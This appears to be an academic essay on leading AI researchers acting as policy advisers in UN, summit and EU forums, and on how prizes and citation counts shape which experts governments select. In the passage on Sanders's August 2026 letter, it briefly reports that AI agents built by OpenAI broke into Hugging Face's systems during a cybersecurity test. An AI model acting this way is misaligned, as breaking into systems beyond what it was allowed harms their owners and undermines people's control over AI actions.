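# Leading AI scientists as policy entrepreneurs in international AI forums

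## Scientists as policy entrepreneurs, and the forums they entered

Since 2023 a handful of prominent artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have taken part in international diplomacy about their field. They have briefed the UN Security Council, joined advisory bodies at the United Nations and led scientific assessments for governments. Some of them came to this work after warning the public that the technology they had helped to build might escape human control, or even kill everyone. Others who have spoken in the same forums think those warnings are wrong. Political scientists have written about experts in this position for decades, often in arms control or environmental policy. Their ideas of the policy entrepreneur, the epistemic community and the honest broker each explain part of what the AI researchers have done, but each also fails to fit some of it.

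### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Prakash (2023) reported on 1 May 2023, in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, that Geoffrey Hinton, who helped pioneer the techniques behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had left Google. Hinton said he had resigned specifically to talk about the dangers. Hamilton (2023) gives his reasoning in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*. By Hinton's figures, the technology behind ChatGPT had at most a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain. Yet GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any one person, so its learning algorithm might be better than the brain's. Copies of a model can also share what they have learned almost instantly, which people cannot do.

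Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award (the main prize in computing) with Hinton and Yann LeCun, moved more slowly. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls that he first looked for ChatGPT's mistakes and found some, but was impressed within a month or two. He had once thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away; in 2023 he revised that to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He had already read the argument about loss of control (a situation in which humans can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system) in a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He had accepted it intellectually but carried on with his research much as before.

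Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May he and Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter, joined the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in signing the one-sentence statement in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

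At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government appointed Bengio chair of what became the International AI Safety Report ("the Report"). In 2026 he became co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the UN Panel") with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate. The UN's *Panel Members* lists the UN Panel's 40 members.

Officials knew Bengio as a leader of working groups well before he thought that AI might end in catastrophe, so his warnings may not fully explain his appointments. He took part in the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017–2018, led a working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, from 2020 to 2022, and then worked with UNESCO on AI governance.

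### The policy entrepreneur

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three mostly independent streams. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that the problem stream contains the issues competing for policymakers' attention, the policy stream contains ideas and worked-out solutions from people inside and outside government, and the political stream includes factors such as the national mood. A policy window is a short period in which a problem, an available solution and political will coincide, making action possible.

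Someone still has to join the three streams. Kingdon calls this person a policy entrepreneur, someone who spends time, reputation or money to get a problem and a preferred solution onto the official agenda. *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?* (Mintrom, 2019) adds that such people need credibility, which they can get from expertise, a position in or near government, or a compelling life story. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2013) points out that attention to a problem can shift dramatically without policy changing, because policymakers must also be willing and able to solve it.

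Hinton meets half of this definition well. He had the expertise, and giving up a senior job to warn people made his story very compelling. But in May 2023 he lacked a solution. He suggested a global agreement modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention as a first step, but Hamilton notes that the convention did not stop the likely chlorine and sarin attacks in Syria in 2017 and 2018. A more basic problem is that such a treaty would deal with states that turn AI into weapons, whereas Hinton's new worry was about machines that outthink everybody, including their owners. The organisers of the pause letter look more like Kingdon's entrepreneurs because they had proposals ready: new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits, and liability for harm.

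The framework is also hard to apply to international forums. Kingdon studied Washington, which has one government and one political mood at a time. The United Nations has 193 member states, and a policy window can be open in London while it is closed in Moscow. DeLeo and colleagues treat international organisations as a recent extension of the theory, and they repeat a complaint that researchers who use its vocabulary often mean different things by it. The term "policy entrepreneur", for example, is easily applied to anyone who actively promotes a cause. Of the 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that DeLeo and colleagues found, only 334 applied the theory rather than just mentioning it.

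### The epistemic community, and a field that does not agree

Kingdon's entrepreneur may act for a network. The standard account of expert networks in diplomacy is Haas's *Introduction* (1992), which opens a journal issue on the subject. Haas describes an epistemic community as a network of experts whose authority rests on recognised knowledge and who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a policy project. Ministers who are uncertain how a technical problem will affect their country turn to experts who can tell them, and those experts end up helping the state work out what its interests are.

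Of those four items, the community meets the one on shared values, because Bengio credits the colleagues who oppose him with the same humanist values as his own. It does not meet the one on shared beliefs about causes. Bengio describes strong disagreement among top AI researchers about the major risks, especially the existential ones. The Center for AI Safety recorded that executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had signed the extinction statement, while Meta's leaders had not. LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time.

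AI scientists also lack shared standards of proof, which may be the deeper problem. Physicists who disagree about a measurement can at least agree on what would settle it. AI researchers are used to settling arguments with experiments, but Bengio concedes that nobody has past experience with machines more capable than people from which to draw statistics, so he and his critics have to reason about the future as social scientists do. The scientists also seem to lack a common policy project, since even Hinton and Bengio did not sign the same letters.

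Divisions among AI researchers were less obvious a few years earlier. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied Haas's idea to them and found them fairly cohesive. His leading example was the campaign against lethal autonomous weapons, which included an open letter signed by 4,500 AI and robotics researchers and helped bring the subject before a UN arms-control forum. Belfield counted campaigners and NGO staff as part of the community and concentrated on laboratories in the United States and Europe, which probably made agreement easier to find. He named whether the community would stay cohesive as a key question for further research. In 2023 it divided fairly clearly, at least over extinction risk.

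The definition of an epistemic community can be loosened. Adler (1992) studied the American arms-control experts whose ideas led to the treaty regime on anti-ballistic missiles, and found several factions that shared some ground against common rivals. By that standard the signatories of the extinction statement might count as a community, but so might their opponents. A government advised by two communities, both with Turing laureates, can pick the one it prefers. *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations* (Machoň 2023) reports a view from the later literature that a community's influence depends mainly on its internal coherence, more than on its members' expertise, which makes the division a bigger problem for the AI researchers.

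The UN Panel does not resolve the split, and it would be odd to expect it to, because Haas's epistemic communities form around beliefs their members already share, and the Panel's membership is broad. The UN lists members from all five of its regions, including a philosopher of technology, a specialist in children's rights and employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta.

### The honest broker

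Haas's experts want a particular policy. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr. considers whether scientists should, and describes four roles for them. According to a review in American Scientist, he illustrates the roles with a visitor who asks a local where to eat. The pure scientist offers facts about a healthy diet. The science arbiter, like a hotel concierge, answers whatever the visitor asks. The issue advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant, and the honest broker provides information on all the restaurants.

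An honest broker is an adviser who sets out the options and the evidence without pressing for one choice. *Devaluing Science*, in The New Atlantis, quotes Pielke's definition, in which the broker tries "to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice" and the decision-maker then narrows it by his or her own values. Pielke scorns the stealth issue advocate, his term in *Making sense of science in policy and politics* for someone who hides a cause behind a façade of science, but he does not think advocacy itself is disreputable.

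Bengio's official roles call for something like a broker. Outside them he is plainly an advocate, although in 2023 he had urged AI researchers not to present themselves as "a staunch advocate of a single view". In a 2026 CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he said it was urgent to stop the advance toward more capable systems that nobody knows how to control, and singled out the computing power used to train the next generation. He was less definite about the means, and said the right pace and regulation were worth discussing. He is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI differently from the leading companies, so he has at least an intellectual stake in which approach wins.

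He says all this on the record and under his own name, so it is not stealth advocacy. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, a 4S essay on Pielke's work, offers a possible defence of the double role by observing that honest brokers are more often organisations than people. Forty panel members, or a large team of authors, can present the evidence evenly while their chair campaigns in his own time. That works if diplomats separate the group's findings from the chair's campaigning, but a delegate who dislikes the findings has good reason not to.

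### What each forum can do

The forums differ widely in their power to compel action. The UN Security Council has 15 members, five of them with a veto. Its decisions bind all UN member states, and it can impose sanctions or authorise force. A scientist who briefs it speaks for a few minutes and has no vote or role in drafting.

Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions on a subject like AI are recommendations, but it can set up new bodies and appoint people to them, as it did with the UN Panel. The Panel reports to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the "Global Dialogue"), a meeting of governments.

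The UN Secretary-General can create advisory bodies on his own authority. In 2023 he created the High-Level Advisory Body on AI ("the Advisory Body"), which worked until 2024. Its members could propose anything they agreed on, but governments were free to ignore their proposals.

The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park, are held outside the UN. The host government decides whom to invite and leads the drafting of a declaration. The declaration carries political weight but is not legally binding, and any country may decline to sign it. A host can also commission work, which is how the Report began.

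Scientists have the most control over the text of a commissioned assessment such as the Report, because they write it themselves, but that text obliges governments to do the least. Security Council texts oblige governments to do the most, and scientists have the least control over what they say.

Researchers entered these forums in the following order.

| Date | Researcher | Forum and role | Who appointed or invited |
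|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Yi Zeng | Security Council, briefer | The Council, under the British presidency |
| August 2023 | Yoshua Bengio, Fei-Fei Li | Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, members | UN Secretary-General |
| October 2023 | Yi Zeng | The Advisory Body, member | UN Secretary-General |
| November 2023 | Yoshua Bengio | The Report, chair | British government, as summit host |
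| December 2024 | Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li | Security Council, briefers | The Council, under the US presidency |
| September 2025 | Yoshua Bengio, Yejin Choi | Security Council, briefers | The Council, under the South Korean presidency |
| February 2026 | Yoshua Bengio and 39 others | The UN Panel, members | UN General Assembly |

Hinton is in none of the rows, but he may never have wanted a post, so his absence proves little. LeCun's presence is more informative. He rejects the extinction claim (that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans), yet he addressed the Security Council nine months before Bengio did. Researchers therefore did not need to have issued a public warning to speak there.

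### From standing to effect

For a scientist's reputation to change what governments do, five things have to happen in order. First, the scientist needs standing, which is recognition by peers, through prizes, citations and posts, that outsiders take as a sign of authority. Second, someone with the power to appoint or invite has to select this scientist over others with similar standing. Third, selection gives the scientist a platform, which may be a ten-minute briefing or a chair held for years. Fourth, some of what the scientist says from that platform has to reach a text that governments agree on. Fifth, a government or company has to do something because of the text that it would not otherwise have done.

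Each link in the chain can fail. Machoň cites critics of Haas who say his followers take experts' access to decision-makers for granted, and so skip the selection link. In Machoň's own case, the UN talks on space debris, expert influence extended at least as far as the text, though different groups were involved at different stages. Professional bodies outside government, such as the International Astronautical Federation, helped to get debris onto the agenda of the UN's outer space committee. Experts in an intergovernmental organisation then influenced the text of the guidelines the committee later adopted against creating more debris.

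Scientists' influence on the text is also the easiest to overstate. A sentence in a declaration may match what a researcher said six months earlier because the diplomats listened, or because the host's officials already intended to write it. Process tracing tests a causal claim about one case by looking for the evidence that each rival explanation should have left. It can sometimes distinguish between these explanations if early drafts survive and someone recorded who proposed what. Scientists' influence on a declaration's effects is even harder to establish. Haas, who had good reason to emphasize the influence of experts, accepted that they can shape the form of a policy, but that the distribution of power among states largely determines how far governments act on it.

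## What prizes and citation counts buy in diplomacy

Few senators or heads of government can judge a paper on neural networks, but they recognise a Nobel Prize. A prize or a citation record attracts journalists, whose coverage makes the scientist someone politicians can quote and campaigners want to sign their letters. It also makes the scientist a safe choice for officials with one seat to offer an outside expert. Geoffrey Hinton's public role since 2024 fits this description well, although his effect on what governments did next is much harder to find.

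### The prizes

The 2018 Turing Award honoured Bengio, Hinton and LeCun for their work on deep neural networks, the layered programs, loosely modelled on brain cells, behind today's chatbots. Most people have never heard of the award. CBS News introduced Bengio as the most cited scientist alive and one of the "godfathers" of AI.

The Nobel needs no explanation. Hinton shared the 2024 physics prize with John Hopfield for work on artificial neural networks, and HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) observes that the press now routinely attaches it to his name. He was already famous for his warnings, but the prize gave him new occasions to speak, starting with the Nobel banquet in December 2024, where he spent much of his short speech on the dangers of AI. In a documentary quoted in Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, he says that his reputation makes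 him a spokesman and that he has a duty to use it fully for this cause.

Andrew Yao's career shows that a prize can also be useful across a political divide. Yao won the 2000 Turing Award and later moved from Princeton to Tsinghua University in Beijing. He has helped to convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements. In 2024 Xi Jinping answered a letter from him, and Chinese state media publicised the reply. The top American computing prize and a letter from Xi make him close to ideal for Western organisers who want a Chinese signatory. But he won the prize for work on the theory of computation, including complexity and cryptography, so it is good evidence of his ability but weak evidence that he can foresee what neural networks will do.

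### Quotations and signatures

Bernie Sanders, a left-wing US senator, has relied heavily on scientists' credentials. On 25 February 2026, he told the Senate that many experts, "including the godfather of AI, Dr. Geoffrey Hinton", had told him there was a real chance of humans losing control to AI (Congressional Record, 2026). Moments later he said that he was no computer scientist and had failed physics in college. Without technical expertise of his own, he needed someone else's authority for the claim, and citing Hinton saved him from explaining the argument at length.

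Sanders did the same with Bengio that summer. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 10 August Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asking them to pause AI development. He quoted "Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist in the world", as saying that such incidents "should serve as a wake-up call". Bengio does not ask for a pause in the quoted words. He does want companies to stop building more capable systems, so Sanders was not misusing him, but the demand in the letter is the senator's, and Bengio's citation record helps give it weight.

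A signature on an open letter is a weaker endorsement, because the organisers write the text and the laureate only agrees to it. Two letters in 2025 relied on such signatures, and Hinton and Bengio signed both. Maria Ressa announced the first, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, on 22 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. The call asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. A month later the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which asked for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks.

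These requests were more specific than the single sentence on extinction risk that the two had signed in 2023. The Red Lines call set a deadline, and the superintelligence statement asked for a ban until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely. The consensus condition gives scientists as a group something close to a veto over lifting the ban. It could also keep the ban in place for a very long time, since AI researchers do not even agree on whether the danger is real.

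Laureates' names helped get both letters into the news, but getting governments to act is harder. With the Red Lines deadline close, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still appealing for urgent international agreement on four "guardrails" for AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Both letters were also signed by laureates in fields far from computing. A Nobel-winning economist's signature makes a letter more prominent but doesn't strengthen its technical case.

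### Hinton in Washington and Dublin

Hinton briefed politicians twice in the autumn of 2026. Sanders arranged the first meeting, for members of Congress, on 16 September. Curi (2026) reported in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* that his letter to colleagues promised "some of the leading experts in the world". The other guests were Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Cotra probably knew more about the break-in than Hinton, but the headlines focused on him.

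Asked afterwards how long Congress had to act, Hinton said "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026). He called the break-in a "little Chernobyl" and said that AI was now designing better AI.

The audience was narrower than the publicity suggests, with only one Republican senator, John Kennedy of Louisiana, attending. The meeting was a briefing, not a hearing, so nobody testified under oath and, according to HuffPost Greece, no official record exists. The timing was also poor. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, published the same day, Everett and Gold (2026) judged the window for Congress to act before the November elections "essentially shut".

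A week later, Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Sanders had already announced a bill against new data centres in February and asked companies for a pause in August, so Hinton's briefing is hard to credit for it. Hinton's visit might have brought over other members, but the public reactions don't help much in deciding whether it did. Rand Paul, a Republican senator, objected to Hinton's proposal for a law requiring shutdown mechanisms in advanced models because of what it might do to innovation, according to an automatically generated summary in HuffPost Greece. Those who spoke in support had hardly been opponents before. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay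 zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat in the House, said humans must control AI and not the other way round, and that Sanders spoke of growing urgency among his colleagues.

The second briefing took place on 13 November in Dublin, where the leaders of the 27 EU countries met for their first summit devoted to AI. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, invited two outsiders, according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, spoke on European competitiveness, and Hinton joined the session on society, security and international governance.

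Two days earlier, Hinton had said what he planned to tell the leaders. He used to warn that AI might outsmart people within ten years, but he had been listening to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, who thought it might happen in the next 18 months. Hinton found this terrifying and said he would pass it on, La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) reported. A prize can give a platform to other people's judgements as well as the winner's own. The EU had invited a Nobel laureate, who planned to relay the forecast of a researcher who has no Nobel and whom few of the leaders had probably heard of.

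Mensch's message is easier to find than Hinton's in what the leaders said afterwards. Mensch told them that Europe had the technology and the talent and now needed speed, money and coordination. Emmanuel Macron then posted that Europe had the talent, the energy and the technology, and must invest more, decide faster and act together. Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026), an AFP report, includes both statements but quotes nothing Hinton said in the room. The similarity is weak evidence that Mensch influenced Macron, because Macron had already championed Mistral for years.

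Hinton's subjects did come up. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) reports that Costa called clear oversight a condition for public trust and said the EU's experience with its own AI law could help shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Estonia and Finland asked for a common EU system for responding to serious AI incidents. However, caleaeuropeana.ro's *Von der Leyen* records that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had already said before the meeting that leaders would discuss AI slipping out of control. Hinton's presence may therefore have been a result of the leaders' concern as much as a cause of it. Nobody had expected a major decision. The leaders agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

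Hinton does not seem to expect briefings to be enough. In an interview that month, he said that a worldwide power cut caused by AI, or a hack that stopped the world's payment systems for a week, might finally bring world leaders to their senses (444, *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót*, 2026). He did not expect even that to move Donald Trump.

### What the citation data show

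Two briefings and a few letters are only anecdotal evidence, so a broader study is useful here. In *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern across all of science. They linked 230,737 papers to their authors, all cited in policy documents by intergovernmental organisations, such as the UN and the World Bank, between 2015 and 2023. Only 0.71% of papers published since 2015 were cited directly in this way.

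If any author of a new paper already had eight or more papers cited in policy documents, the new paper's chance of being cited rose above 10%. Sociologists of science call this a Matthew effect, in which people who already have recognition get more of it. It may help explain why Bengio's name keeps recurring in the forums, though the study counted citations, not appointments like his.

To measure how concentrated the influence was, Asatani and colleagues divided the papers into 23 fields and split the credit for each paper equally among its authors. They ranked the authors in each field by total credit and went down the list until they had covered 30% of the field's policy-cited papers. They called the authors in this top group policy-influential scientists. In climate modelling, the group was 258 people, or 0.62% of the field's policy-cited authors. In data science and AI, it was 3.5%. The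 leading climate modellers also publish together in one dense cluster, whereas those in data science and AI have no clear collaborative core.

The study compared 2,450 matched pairs of climate papers. Each pair had one paper by an influential scientist and another with a very similar abstract, published within a year of it by an entirely different team with no influential members. Policy documents cited 50.1% of the influential scientists' papers and 28.1% of the others, so a paper by an influential scientist was nearly 80% more likely to be cited than one on the same topic by a team without one.

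The comparison is correlational and partly circular, so it does not establish that a famous name brings a paper more policy citations. The researchers identified influential scientists by counting their policy citations, then found that these scientists' papers had more policy citations. Suppose two equally good papers come out on the same subject and, by luck, a UN report cites one of them. That citation adds to its author's count and may help the author qualify as influential. The paper would then count as evidence that influential authors get more policy citations, even though reputation played no part. A cleaner test would rank the scientists on citations up to a certain year and compare only papers published later.

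The matching has other weaknesses. Two papers with similar abstracts can differ in quality, in the journal that published them or in how useful their results are to an official. Of the 258 influential climate modellers, 97 had also written for the IPCC, so some may have helped write the documents that cite them. Some of the influential scientists' papers appear in several pairs, and the study treats those pairs as independent, which makes the result look more precise than it is. Asatani and colleagues first say that the gap "may arise from close relationships" between scientists and policymakers, but later say that professional stature amplifies the uptake of the work, which is a stronger claim than this design supports.

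There are also good reasons not to apply the figure of 1.78 to AI. The researchers ran the paired comparison only on climate papers. Climate science has had a standing body to assess its findings for governments since 1988, while the AI data end in 2023, before the Report or the UN Panel had published anything. In those data, the organisations that cite AI research form a fragmented network with no dominant hub. If a few names do dominate AI diplomacy, they probably gained that position in a different way from climate modellers.

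Citations are a poor measure of what Hinton does. The study's data leave out informal exchanges and the politics of choosing advisers, as its authors acknowledge, and a closed meeting in Dublin produces no citations. Bengio's rank is also based on citations by other researchers, mostly to technical papers on how to make neural networks work, rather than citations by the UN.

### "He built it, so he knows"

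Politicians who cite these scientists rarely say why a prize for neural networks should make someone an authority on catastrophe. Written out with its missing steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Hinton did foundational work on neural networks.
2. People who did that work understand today's AI systems better than others do.
3. People who understand the systems best can best judge how dangerous their successors will be.
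4. People who can best judge the danger know best what governments should do about it.

Few people dispute that Hinton did the work, and the prizes are strong evidence of it. But having done it gives him only a partial understanding of today's systems. He certainly knows how engineers train them. However, in the same February speech in which he cited Hinton, Sanders told the Senate that the experts who make AI admit they do not fully understand how it reaches decisions. That is a fair reason for worry, and it also limits how much authority anyone can get from having built AI.

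It is even less safe to assume that someone who understands AI can forecast it. Hinton and Bengio were both at the top of their field when they made forecasts that turned out wrong. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Bengio made the opposite mistake by expecting human-level AI to come much later, and he told CBS News that he should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier.

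There is also no agreed method for producing the numbers. In December 2024 Hinton put the risk of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%. In September 2026 Christiano, whose warning Hinton took to Dublin, gave a 15% chance of catastrophic loss of control within three years. In November he spoke of something like a coin flip if the laboratories build as fast as they can. These estimates are for different events under different conditions, and La Nouvelle Tribune fairly calls Christiano's subjective. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said a 10% figure from Hinton was "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker. Huang had a large interest in saying so, since Nvidia made its fortune selling the chips that AI runs on, but he was right that no experiment or theory produces the number.

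Advice on policy needs yet another kind of knowledge. NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir"* (2026) reports that Hinton wants developers to show an independent body that an advanced model is safe before they release it, much as drug companies must. This may well be a good idea, but whether it would work depends on what safety tests can detect and whether countries would enforce them. Someone who has run a drug regulator might know more about much of this than someone who helped make neural networks trainable.

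Hinton's defenders reasonably reply that nobody else has a track record of forecasting machines more capable than people either, so a government that ignores AI researchers for lack of one has no better group to turn to. Hinton's warning also goes partly against his own interest. He gave up a senior job to make it, and he now says that humanity might have been better off without the technology that made him famous. People are seldom that hard on their life's work without a reason, so he is probably sincere, but that doesn't make his forecast accurate.

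The argument is stronger when it is narrower. A leading researcher is well placed to report that no known method guarantees control of a system much more capable than its makers, because that describes the current state of research and requires no forecast. This gives governments good reason to fund research and demand tests, but it does not justify a figure of 18 months or a permanent ban.

### One prize, opposite conclusions

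Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun rejects that claim. Their disagreement shows that building neural networks is not enough to make someone right about their dangers.

Two of the three winners are worried, but this majority is weak evidence because the sample is very small and the three are not independent of one another. LeCun worked in Hinton's Toronto laboratory as a young researcher, and all three spent decades promoting the same unfashionable idea. Bengio's citation record does not settle the disagreement either, since researchers cite his papers for their methods and not for his views on catastrophe. To choose between the laureates, a minister has to assess their arguments, which the prize seemed to make unnecessary. A minister who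 does not want to do this can quote the laureate who already agrees with the government.

A government with its own technical staff has less need of prizes or citation counts. Burnham drew his warning about self-improving AI from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, and from talks with company heads. One of them was Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AI to predict protein structures. 10 Downing Street introduced him by his company post and did not mention the prize.

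## How governments and the UN chose their experts

A prize makes a scientist a plausible choice but does not guarantee selection. Since 2023, host governments, national ministries, the Security Council, the UN Secretary-General and the General Assembly have each chosen AI researchers, under different rules about who may object. The public record covers these procedures fairly well but the motives behind the choices poorly.

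### Britain picks a chair

At Bletchley Park, 29 countries and the European Union agreed to support a report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The UK government announced in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) that, as host, it had commissioned Bengio to lead the report. It cited his Turing Award and his membership of the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. The participants did not elect him, the announcement named no other candidates, and the government does not seem to have held an open competition.

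Three months after this appointment, the UK government published the rules for the Report in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They let the chair, whom Britain had chosen, appoint the writers and senior advisers, who make up most of the other experts. A secretariat hosted by the British government advises him on whom to recruit, but the final choice is his. He also has the last word on the Report's scope and wording.

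Other governments had no formal vote on Bengio, although a country that disliked him could have stayed away and made the Report look less international. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), Britain later agreed with the participating countries to keep running the secretariat until the Report found a permanent home, with Bengio staying on as chair for 2025.

### Governments nominate the Report's advisers

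Each participating country nominates one member of the Report's Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. Each country sets its own criteria for choosing a nominee, and the rules give no country a say over another's choice. A nominee who still disagrees with a near-final draft can have the disagreement noted in a footnote or appendix, but cannot block the text.

Countries used this freedom in different ways. The membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, has 33 places, two of them vacant. Judging by their posts, 19 of the 31 people named worked for governments, public agencies or intergovernmental organisations. China nominated Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and India nominated Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Japan nominated Sony's chief technology officer, and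 the United States nominated a lawyer, the deputy general counsel for AI at the Department of Commerce.

That may be a sensible way to staff a body that reads drafts for ministries. But it means that some of the "experts" are qualified mainly by their government's trust, and scientific standing helps a candidate much less than on the other routes.

### The Security Council invites briefers

The Security Council's presidency rotates every month. The president proposes briefers, and the Council decides whether to invite them. Rule 39 of its rules of procedure allows it to invite UN staff or other persons "whom it considers competent for the purpose". Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Rare rule 39 vote on inviting a briefer*, explain that a contested invitation needs nine votes out of 15. No permanent member can veto the invitation, because the question is procedural.

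Contested invitations are very rare. By March 2023 the Council had voted on four under rule 39, and it rejected all of them. In October 2020 Russia held the presidency and proposed José Bustani, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, for a meeting on Syria. Britain objected on behalf of six countries that he had left the organisation many years before it took up the Syrian case. China defended his "rich experience". Three members voted for him, six voted against and six abstained, so he could not speak. The Russian ambassador read out Bustani's remarks anyway as part of Russia's national statement.

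Bustani had run the relevant organisation, about as strong a credential as a briefer can have, yet members still judged his competence largely according to their alliances. The other recent case had little to do with expertise. Sievers and Daws (2023), in *Council's fourth ever vote under Rule 39 rejects a briefer on Ukraine*, describe how members refused to hear an official of the self-declared Donetsk People's Republic because inviting her might imply recognition. Russia had suggested her while Mozambique held the presidency, so a president's list may include other members' candidates. Ghana, which voted to hear her, said it had consistently supported the president's choice of briefers. Most members seem to do the same most of the time, so a president can choose briefers fairly freely.

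Britain, the United States and South Korea have used that freedom to invite AI researchers, and each choice has a plausible political reason. Britain invited Yi Zeng when it was preparing the Bletchley summit and wanted China to attend, which it did. The United States invited LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, who both worked in America, LeCun for an American company. South Korea invited Yejin Choi, who was born there, and Bengio, who had delivered the Report's interim version in time for the summit that South Korea co-hosted in May 2024.

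All of this is inference, because Rule 39 does not require a president to give reasons. The choices could equally have been apolitical, since all five briefers are prominent researchers who speak well in public. The American choice also fits the political explanation badly. The Biden administration had joined the Bletchley declaration and set up an AI safety institute, yet it invited the best-known critic of the claim that AI could cause human extinction. Perhaps it wanted to reassure other countries that AI was worth having. But if a theory about motives is flexible enough to explain that choice too, five cases are too few to test it.

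### The Secretary-General picks 39 people

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had much more freedom in choosing the Advisory Body. The UN first proposed such a body in 2020 and called for nominations in the summer of 2023. People could nominate themselves until 31 August. In the call, which appears in eTrade for all's *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, the UN asked for expertise in AI governance or in a field where people use AI, and promised a membership balanced by geography, gender, age and discipline. It said it would judge nominees by their "suitability, capacity and willingness to contribute", criteria that could justify almost any selection.

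The United Nations received more than 2,000 nominations, according to its *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Guterres announced 39 members on 26 October, eight weeks after the deadline, choosing fewer than one nominee in fifty. Governments did not vote on the list and had no formal way to object to a name on it.

The UN originally planned for up to 32 experts, according to the United Nations' *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. The body grew by seven seats during selection, perhaps because there were many strong candidates, or because the UN had more governments and regions to satisfy than it had places. The second explanation seems more typical of the UN, but the published documents don't show which is correct.

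### The General Assembly appoints the UN Panel

Governments kept more control over the UN Panel. The UN General Assembly set its rules in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution passed by consensus on 26 August. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint for three years. He had to choose them for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographic and gender balance, and to give "due consideration" to government nominations. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees were ineligible. Candidates had to disclose any conflict of interest, but the resolution contains no rule that a conflict disqualifies them.

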